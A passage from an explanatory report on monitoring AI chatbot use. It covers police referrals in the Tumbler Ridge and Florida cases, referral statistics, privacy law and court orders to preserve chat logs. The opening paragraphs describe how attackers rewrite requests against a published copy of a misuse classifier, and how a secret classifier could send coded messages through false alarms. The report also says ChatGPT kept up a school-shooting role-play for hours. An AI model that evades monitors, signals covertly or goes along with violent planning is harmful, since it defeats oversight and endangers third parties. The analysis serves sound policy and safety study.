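Publishing the classifier's weights lets the customer inspect it, but also helps the people the monitor is supposed to catch. An attacker can run a copy of the classifier and rewrite a request until it passes, and the same wording will probably pass the original too. Rowstron concedes that his system can't keep planted instructions away from the model, because the model has to read the files that contain them. The system does keep a signed record of what the model read, which may help prove the deception afterwards.

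The verifiably-scoped monitoring paper suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each run. If an attacker's wording fools one of four models, it succeeds a quarter of the time. Random choice doesn't help if the wording fools all four, which is quite possible for models with similar training. The paper also suggests that each side add a secret filter for planted instructions that can only read the text and return a very short answer. The customer then can't inspect the provider's filter, which brings back a little of the original problem.

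A reader of the post proposed going further and keeping the classifier secret. Such a classifier could raise a false alarm as a coded message, for example whenever a customer used a certain technique. The reader thought that leaking a few bits might be acceptable, or that five models from companies in five countries could vote, so that three would have to collude to send a message.

The customer also has to approve every change of scope, and keeping the classifier secret would not solve that problem. If criminals invent a new kind of attack, the provider can't search existing customers' records for it until those customers sign a new plan. Most hospitals would presumably sign within days. A company that was using the new attack could refuse or delay, and the provider would have to decide, without having seen any evidence, whether to cut it off.

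## When a flagged conversation reaches a person, and then the police

Businesses can negotiate over who reads their flagged text, but people with personal ChatGPT or Claude accounts can't. When a monitor flags a conversation about violence, the provider's staff may read it and report the user to the police. Two cases from 2026 drew criticism for opposite reasons. OpenAI reviewed a user's conversations about gun violence and did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people in British Columbia. Anthropic reported a Florida woman for threats that she said she had written in a kind of diary.

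### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people. At her former school, she killed an education assistant and five children aged 12 and 13, then killed herself. The attack injured another 25 people, according to WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

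O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what the company knew in a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February. An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the shooter's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

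The victims' families and the province say OpenAI knew more than that. Families filed seven lawsuits in April, and teachers, students and a principal filed more on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) counts 37 other US suits over the shooting. The province wants damages, changes to ChatGPT and the shooter's chat logs. In September the April cases were still pending and OpenAI had not answered the province's complaint, so the claims in these suits are still allegations.

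The most serious allegation is that members of the safety team recommended calling the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Press reports repeat the allegation without independently confirming it, and much of that coverage also relies on the Journal. OpenAI disputes some details. Some plaintiffs say the decision was Chris Lehane's, the company's chief global affairs officer, but another executive called that claim "absolutely false" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

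The chat logs would help show how clear the warning was. OpenAI gave them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack but has refused to share them with British Columbia, as the province's attorney general told Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Until the logs are made public, nobody outside the company and the police can tell whether reviewers had read a plan or violent fantasies.

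Both sides agree that the monitor flagged the account and that a person reviewed it, so a more accurate classifier would have changed nothing in June 2025. The ban may have made matters worse, because OpenAI lost track of a user it had found worrying while she kept using ChatGPT.

### The diary in Florida

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" immediately. About 20 hours later, a message from the same account mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’* takes these details from press coverage of the arrest report. Anthropic's system flagged the conversation. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it. Lee County deputies detained the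 woman at home without incident.

Tom's Hardware checked the court records for *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* and found a felony charge, dated 30 September, for a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The "diary" explanation comes from the sheriff, who told a local station what the woman had said to investigators, according to Dellinger's (2026) *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*. She also denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The charge was still pending in the early reports.

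Her defence may depend on who could read the chat. The Florida law applies to a threat made in a way that lets another person view it. A conversation with Claude might qualify because Anthropic's staff can read what its monitor flags, while a private diary presumably would not. If a court accepts that reasoning, monitoring would have helped to make the threat a crime as well as revealing it.

### From a flag to a referral

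OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged text in context and dismisses the case, acts against the account or escalates it.
3. In the small share of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
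4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Anthropic seems to follow a similar path, judging by the arrest report in the Florida case, but it has published less about its criteria. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary referrals within six weeks and no published threshold for either. The closest equivalents are Anthropic's rules on disclosing user data:

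| Company and document | When it may or will disclose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | It "may refer" a case with an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | It notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Anthropic, privacy policy, September 2026 | It believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property |
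| Anthropic, report on government requests, late 2025 | There is a danger of death or serious physical injury |
| Anthropic, support page | An emergency may cause imminent physical harm or death, and prompt disclosure may prevent it |

Anthropic's privacy policy is the broadest of these because it covers damage to property and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. The last two rows are about requests from the authorities, so they don't specify when Anthropic will contact the police on its own initiative.

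The August 2025 wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which also said the company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026, OpenAI had replaced "may refer" with a statement that it notifies the police. It had also stopped requiring users to state the target, means and timing of an attack, so reviewers can now refer a case when some of these are missing.

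Some of these changes began before the Tumbler Ridge attack. O'Leary wrote 16 days after it that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that it would refer the shooter's account to the police under the new criteria. If those criteria were already in force before 10 February, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a warning in time. Such a search would require the provider to keep the text of banned users' conversations and have staff reread many of them.

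After meeting Canadian ministers, OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, better detect banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that Justice Minister Sean Fraser had warned that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not.

### Why a different threshold wouldn't fix both cases

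The Florida messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met even a strict threshold for reporting. By OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge conversations contained no such imminent plan. A provider that looks only for explicit plans would report the Florida woman, who says she was venting, and miss the Tumbler Ridge teenager, who went on to kill. The two cases therefore can't be explained just by saying that OpenAI's threshold was too high and Anthropic's too low.

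The word "imminent" causes a separate problem. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew its date could have concluded that it didn't meet the threshold. This kind of threshold suits emergency calls, where someone has to act within hours, but works poorly when a person returns to the subject of violence for months.

Looser criteria help with cases like Tumbler Ridge, but they don't help a reviewer decide whether an explicit threat is serious. The useful facts are often outside the conversation, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone before. The police can look these up, but the provider usually can't. The provider could learn more without involving the police by having the chatbot ask what the user means. British Columbia objects that OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to assume good intentions without asking. Someone planning an attack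 can lie, but a person writing a novel would have a chance to say so before a reviewer read the draft.

Providers can also take steps short of calling the police. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, OpenAI notifies parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violent threats. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. In October, it said ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person.

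A model can refuse to help with an attack without reducing the user's privacy, but it does not always refuse. According to a report by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, cited at a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport, ChatGPT refused 48% of requests about launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* gives these figures without describing the test.

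### How often companies go to the police

Transparency reports mostly count requests that the authorities send to a company. Referrals go the other way, and companies publish much less about them.

| What the figure counts | Period | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's referrals to the police | A typical year before the change | About 15 to 30 | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Mint |
| OpenAI's referrals to the police | July–September 2026 | Over 200 | OpenAI, relayed by Rijo |
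| Emergency requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 10, with data disclosed in 1 | OpenAI |
| Emergency requests to OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 28 | OpenAI |
| Emergency requests to Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 0 | Anthropic, relayed by Tom's Hardware |

Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* attributes the older estimate of OpenAI's referrals to unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. Fifteen to 30 referrals a year is about four to eight a quarter, so 200 in a quarter would be 27 to 53 times as many. More users, better detection and looser criteria could each have contributed, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

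Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests. OpenAI publishes more detail about government requests for late 2025, including how many accounts it disclosed data from. The law requires reports of child abuse, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives an exact count of 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026.

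Anthropic's figure of zero emergency requests doesn't include its own referrals. Press reports have described a few. In August 2026 a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who neither arrested nor charged him. The same month, the FBI alerted police in San Antonio to "an Anthropic AI chat" about shooting at an elementary school, and the police arrested a 22-year-old man.

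### Lives saved and people wrongly reported

The case for referrals is that a warning may stop someone who is about to kill, and a police visit is a minor harm by comparison. Tech Against Terrorism gave the Southport inquiry a list of more than 30 cases, with over 70 deaths, in which AI had helped attackers. The list shows that some attackers leave traces in chatbots, but not how many deaths referrals could have prevented. That depends on whether the provider detected the conversation in time and what the police then did.

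OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", citing two news reports. In one, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the warning on through Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That objection matters for any scheme that protects privacy by showing reviewers or police only excerpts. If the replies showed that the man was writing a story with ChatGPT, leaving them out could make fiction look like evidence of a real plan.

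A Florida case is stronger evidence. OpenAI reported a man who had written to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges that included written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation.

One argument against frequent referrals is that a mistaken police visit, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed on appeal. Mint relays the Journal's account of a summer 2025 meeting at which OpenAI staff debated roughly ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the police much more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company also worried about the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced.

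What happens to a reported user also depends heavily on who receives the report. Lee County's sheriff, whose office arrested the Claude user, had been enforcing the same law strictly for years. WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) reports that at least two dozen children in the county had been arrested under the law since the start of 2020, including a boy at the end of fifth grade who said he had texted a friend a joke. Elsewhere in Florida, prosecutors dropped all charges in March 2026 against a man who had posted on X that he would kill the governor. He had called the post "an expression of frustration", according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Charges dismissed against man accused of making social media threats*. Neither case involved a chatbot, but a provider that refers a user has no control over what officials like these do with the case.

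Reviewers have trouble telling fiction and fantasy from planning, even when they have plenty of text. In one case that OpenAI's staff debated, a Texas teenager asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school, and ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours. OpenAI's leaders decided not to refer him to the police. As far as employees know, he has not attacked anyone. That doesn't prove the decision was right, because the evidence was alarming and he may still have been dangerous. If officers had visited him, nobody could now say whether they had prevented a shooting or frightened a boy who was only fantasizing.

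Mental illness among users creates more chances for mistaken referrals. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Ghana Guardian's *Over a Million People Each Week Display Worrying Indicators*. If OpenAI wrongly referred just 1 in 10,000 of these users each week, it would make 56 false referrals, more than three times its actual weekly total of about 15 (200 in a quarter). OpenAI therefore can't be making this mistake anywhere near that often, but reviewers face the same base-rate problem as monitors and have little room to relax the criteria.

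### Whether people stop confiding

Referrals could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may say nothing to a chatbot that might call the police. If so, referrals reduce safety as well as privacy, because the provider gets no warning and no chance to calm the person down. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicide when it cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as a reason not to refer self-harm cases.

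There is little evidence on whether the possibility of being reported changes what people tell ChatGPT. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, described an angry public reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement that it might report users, but that anger doesn't show that people changed what they typed. OpenAI later estimated that more than a million users a week sent messages with clear signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A great many people were therefore still confiding in ChatGPT, though a single estimate can't show how many others had stopped.

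Providers could use aggregate tools like Clio to measure the effect without reading anyone's chats. They could compare the share of conversations in which users disclose violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, and between regions where the news was prominent and regions where it wasn't. A drop would need careful interpretation, since some people would have stopped writing violent fiction and others would have stopped asking for help.

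### The number that would settle most of this

To judge a referral system, an outsider needs to know what share of its referrals were well founded:

share well founded = referrals in which police found a real danger / all referrals with a known outcome

Suppose a hypothetical company used to make 30 referrals a year, of which 20 were well founded. It loosens its criteria and now makes 800, of which 40 are well founded. It finds twice as many dangerous people, but the share of referrals that are right falls from 67% to 5%, and the number of mistaken ones rises from 10 to 760. OpenAI's published total of over 200 referrals could have come from a system that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

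Arrests and convictions are poor measures of whether a referral was well founded. Under Florida's law, the threat itself is the crime, so a conviction doesn't necessarily mean that the person would have carried it out. A referral can also be well founded without leading to an arrest, for example if officers persuade a family to lock up its guns. Measuring this properly would require the police to report back on what they found and someone outside the company to classify the cases by consistent rules.

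The share also leaves out the people a company decided not to report. To estimate how often the company missed a real threat, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers escalated but the company didn't report, and how many of those users later committed violence. Tumbler Ridge is one such case, but without the total, nobody can say whether it was one of 20 unreported cases or one of 20,000.

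Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of its referrals that proved well founded. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It says the report will discuss how effective its safeguards are and include anonymised examples, but it has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

Critics in Canada doubt that voluntary reports are enough. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic, argues that enforceable duties are needed because of the gap between OpenAI's promises and its detailed plans. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to include chatbots in a planned online harms law. By contrast, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asks in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should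 be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

CIPPIC says officials have also discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. Such a panel could apply one threshold to every company and track outcomes. But it would add another group of people reading private conversations, most of them written by users who were never going to hurt anyone.

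## What the law permits, requires and can demand

In the Tumbler Ridge and Florida cases, the companies decided whether to call the police. Canadian privacy law allows but doesn't require a company to disclose personal information when it believes there is a risk of significant harm, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. US law also gives providers wide freedom to monitor users and warn the authorities. Its main requirement is that they report child sexual abuse material they find. But once a provider has stored a conversation, police and opponents in lawsuits may be able to obtain it for reasons unrelated to safety.

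### When US law lets a provider read

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986 restricts companies' access to their users' communications and what they may disclose. According to de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, four exceptions matter most to AI providers:

- The user consents, usually by accepting a privacy policy.
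- The company reads the text in the ordinary course of business.
- The company is protecting its own rights or property.
- In an emergency, the company may tell the authorities what it knows if it reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

A classifier that looks for spam or stolen passwords protects the provider's own service, so the third exception fits it well. Detecting plans to kill a relative has less to do with the provider's property, so the provider would probably rely more on consent. Consent is a weaker legal basis, because critics often question whether accepting a privacy policy counts as consent.

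The emergency exception also affects when a provider can safely call the police. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI might have struggled to show an immediate danger eight months before the attack. The less imminent the danger, the more a company has to rely on another exception, such as consent.

It's also unclear whether the Stored Communications Act, the part of ECPA that covers stored text, applies to chatbots. The Act covers "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services", which typically include phone, email, social media and cloud companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). A chatbot company doesn't carry a message from one person to another, so it could argue that it is the recipient. If a court agreed, the company would be freer to read and disclose chats, and users would lose the Act's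 limits on what the police can demand.

### What European law asks of a monitor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires every use of personal data to have one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6. Consent is a poor basis for misuse monitoring because users must be free to refuse it, and those planning misuse would refuse. A provider is more likely to rely on its "legitimate interests". This basis requires a lawful aim, such as preventing fraud, and processing that is necessary for that aim. The user's interests must also not outweigh the provider's.

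Health information needs a further justification. Suppose Marta Keller, the invented bakery owner from the Clio example, lives in Germany and asks for help with a letter about her baker's cancer. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A company's legitimate interests are not on the list, and the baker has not consented. The chatbot already processes his data when it answers, and a monitor that scores or stores the letter adds another use that the provider has to justify.

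The data minimisation principle in Article 5 allows a provider to process only the data it needs for its purpose. A probe that scores an exchange and keeps nothing is therefore easier to defend than storing text for 30 days. Storage can still be lawful if it helps the provider catch attacks that less intrusive checks miss, but the provider must be able to show this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published detection rates for such monitoring.

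Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Blocking one reply is probably too minor to count. Closing an account that someone needs for work might count, and so might an automatic report to the police. The right doesn't apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human reconsider the decision.

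Adding a human reviewer who approves nearly every flag may not be enough to avoid the GDPR's Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A classifier's score could be treated the same way if the reviewer relies heavily on it.

Minimisation favours fewer human readers, which conflicts with the human check that Article 22 favours. A provider could reduce this conflict by having staff open a conversation after an automated suspension only if the user appeals. This doesn't work for police referrals, because the provider can't ask a suspected attacker for permission first.

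### A duty to report without a duty to search

A US statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires an online provider that finds apparent child sexual abuse material to notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but doesn't require it to search for such material. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* warns that an AI company that comes across such material while inspecting prompts for other reasons may still have to report it.

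The distinction between reporting and searching helps the law survive constitutional challenges. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not searches a company makes of its own servers on its own initiative. But if the government pushes or helps the company enough, a court can treat the company's search as the government's. The search might then need a warrant, and without one a judge could exclude the evidence. A law ordering every provider to scan its users' text could therefore make some offenders harder to convict.

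Federal appeals courts have upheld § 2258A because it lets companies decide whether to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

De Mello Barreto considers this statute as a model for reporting AI misuse. Someone banned by one provider can move to another, and a central body that received reports could warn the other companies. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The governor vetoed it in 2024, but the state enacted a narrower incident-reporting law, SB 53, in 2025.

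This model may discourage monitoring. Suppose one company scans every conversation and finds 500 cases it must report, while a competitor of the same size scans nothing and has nothing to report. The first company pays for investigators and risks lawsuits over mistaken reports, but the second looks safer in the official statistics. Companies can also make themselves unable to monitor. As de Mello Barreto notes, Meta reports abuse material from public Facebook feeds but can't detect it in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default.

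The existing law hasn't had this effect on OpenAI, which sent the national center more than 126,000 reports in the first half of 2026. But automated systems can match known abuse images exactly, and few companies would want to be known for ignoring them. A duty to report signs of violence or weapons research would involve many more doubtful cases, so companies would probably be more tempted not to look.

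### The bank-records model

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 goes further by requiring banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three features that helped the law survive and that a similar AI law could copy: the government needed legal process to get the banks' records, the law covered specific kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to fighting crime.

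A version for AI would require providers to keep records of a few dangerous patterns, such as attempts to build a biological weapon, and the police would need legal process to see them. This would remove much of the incentive not to monitor, because a company couldn't avoid the duty by switching its monitor off.

But banks have a much easier job, because they can tell with certainty whether a cash deposit exceeds $10,000, whereas an AI provider needs a classifier to judge whether a question about a virus is dangerous. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, if the law required the provider to report every flag, it would report about 100,000 harmless conversations to the government. If the law only required the provider to store flagged conversations, it would build a large archive of innocent people's most alarming-looking conversations.

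De Mello Barreto suggests extra safeguards because chats reveal more than bank records. The law could ban the bulk transfer of conversations that weren't flagged, and require deletion after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved the text. It could also stop the police from using the records to pursue lesser offences they happened to find. An independent board could check whether the list of dangerous patterns was growing, and users could sue over improper access. The limit on police use matters most for privacy, because without it a system built to find bioterrorists could become a source of evidence in drug or immigration cases.

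### Whether the Constitution protects a chat

The Supreme Court's older cases suggest that chatbot users have little constitutional privacy protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court applied this doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976. Read broadly, it would let the government obtain almost anything people store online without that counting as a search under the Fourth Amendment.

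*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. Courts have since looked at three features of digital records: how revealing they are, how much they cover, and whether their collection is inescapable and automatic. Chat histories are clearly revealing, and they cover more as more people use chatbots. De Mello Barreto considered inescapable and automatic collection the weakest argument for protecting them, because people choose to type their questions.

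That argument has since become stronger. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police also conduct a search when they obtain phone location data from a company that covers only a limited period, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Okello Chatrie had also made a choice, because he had opted in to Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users don't give up their privacy to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

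*Chatrie* concerned location data, and in May 2026, shortly before the decision, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on chat histories. Courts could fairly easily extend the reasoning in *Chatrie* to chatbot conversations, which can reveal much more than someone's location.

A ruling in users' favour would mainly affect what the government can demand, and perhaps laws that force companies to search. It wouldn't stop a provider from monitoring users on its own initiative. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government may conduct an unconstitutional search if it compels cloud companies to give it access to users' data, especially when those users rely on encryption and confidential computing. On that view, someone who uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) gets a stronger legal claim to privacy as well as technical protection.

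### New reporting duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, so a conversation that merely worries a reviewer probably wouldn't count, and a regulator would learn about an attack after it had happened.

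Canada's proposal deals more directly with conversations. The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026 (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). According to *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce harmful behaviour such as encouraging violence, interrupt certain crisis conversations to direct the user to human help, and publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. Bruno lists no duty to report users to the police.

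| Law | What the company must look for or record | What it must report |
|---|---|---|
| US law on child abuse material | Nothing | Apparent material it finds |
| US Bank Secrecy Act | Customers' identities and transactions | Transactions above a threshold |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Risks of specified harms | Its safety measures and their results |

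British Columbia's premier had called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police. The province's attorney general welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against mandatory referrals to police. He thinks they would encourage companies to watch users more closely, and that a low threshold could expose people to police investigations over what they wrote privately. The same logic could extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist would instead require companies to disclose their policies and judge companies on whether they followed those policies.

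His proposal would make it easier to detect a company that ignored its own rules, but it wouldn't help if the company followed a bad rule. By OpenAI's account, that is roughly what happened before Tumbler Ridge. Bruno also opposes requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation, which he says would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. But he wants a regulator with the power to inspect the evidence behind a company's safety claims. A regulator could at least test whether the threshold was sensible.

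Bill C-34 was still before Parliament in September 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney said late that month that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but The Canadian Press could not establish whether he meant this bill or something new (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). If the bill passes, the new regulator is expected to take 18 months to set up, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

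### The order to stop deleting chats

Litigants may seek stored conversations as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs for copies of their work, and they complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She was not satisfied with the company's answers, and on 13 May she ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

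The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR), according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or to API customers with ZDR, whose text OpenAI hadn't stored. Someone who deleted a chat on 1 June would normally have expected it to be gone by early July, but OpenAI moved such chats to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

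District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's appeal on 26 June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Some users may do this, but people also delete conversations for many ordinary reasons, and the order treated all deletions alike.

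The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

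The European exception is consistent with the GDPR. Article 6 lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or member-state law, so an American court order isn't enough by itself. For more than four months, OpenAI had been under an American order to preserve data even where foreign privacy laws might require deletion.

### The fight over 20 million conversations

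The publishers also wanted to examine conversations that OpenAI ordinarily stored. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), so it doesn't consist of the chats that the preservation order later saved from deletion.

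The two sides then disagreed about who could read the sample. The publishers wanted all of it, while OpenAI (2025) proposed in its appeal to search for text that matched the publishers' articles and hand over only the conversations that contained it. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The parties could use classifiers on the rest to measure what people did with ChatGPT without reading the text.

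OpenAI also argued that removing names doesn't make a conversation private. Its software masked names, contact details and identifying numbers, but could leave in a description of someone's finances or immigration problems. The attack on Clio exploited the same weakness.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq, he reasoned that unrelated chats could be evidence because they might show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. He found that three measures protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phones the government had tapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

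That reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, although the case involved no government search. Stein's argument about relevance is fair, since a sample of only suspected copies couldn't show how common copying was. But classifiers could have answered at least some questions about overall use, and OpenAI complained that the earlier orders never addressed its proposal.

OpenAI complied with the order. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it says it gave access under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

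OpenAI now uses the sample in its own defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats, or about one per 833,000 chats. If the sample is representative, every ten billion chats would contain about 12,000 reproductions, so the publishers could use the figure too.

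The publishers say the sample isn't reliable. In July, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) asks the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, systematic copying. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search tools, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). For providers, deleting users' text on schedule can look like destroying evidence once someone has sued.

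*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting on 2 November 2026 for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the issues without a trial.

### From safety log to evidence

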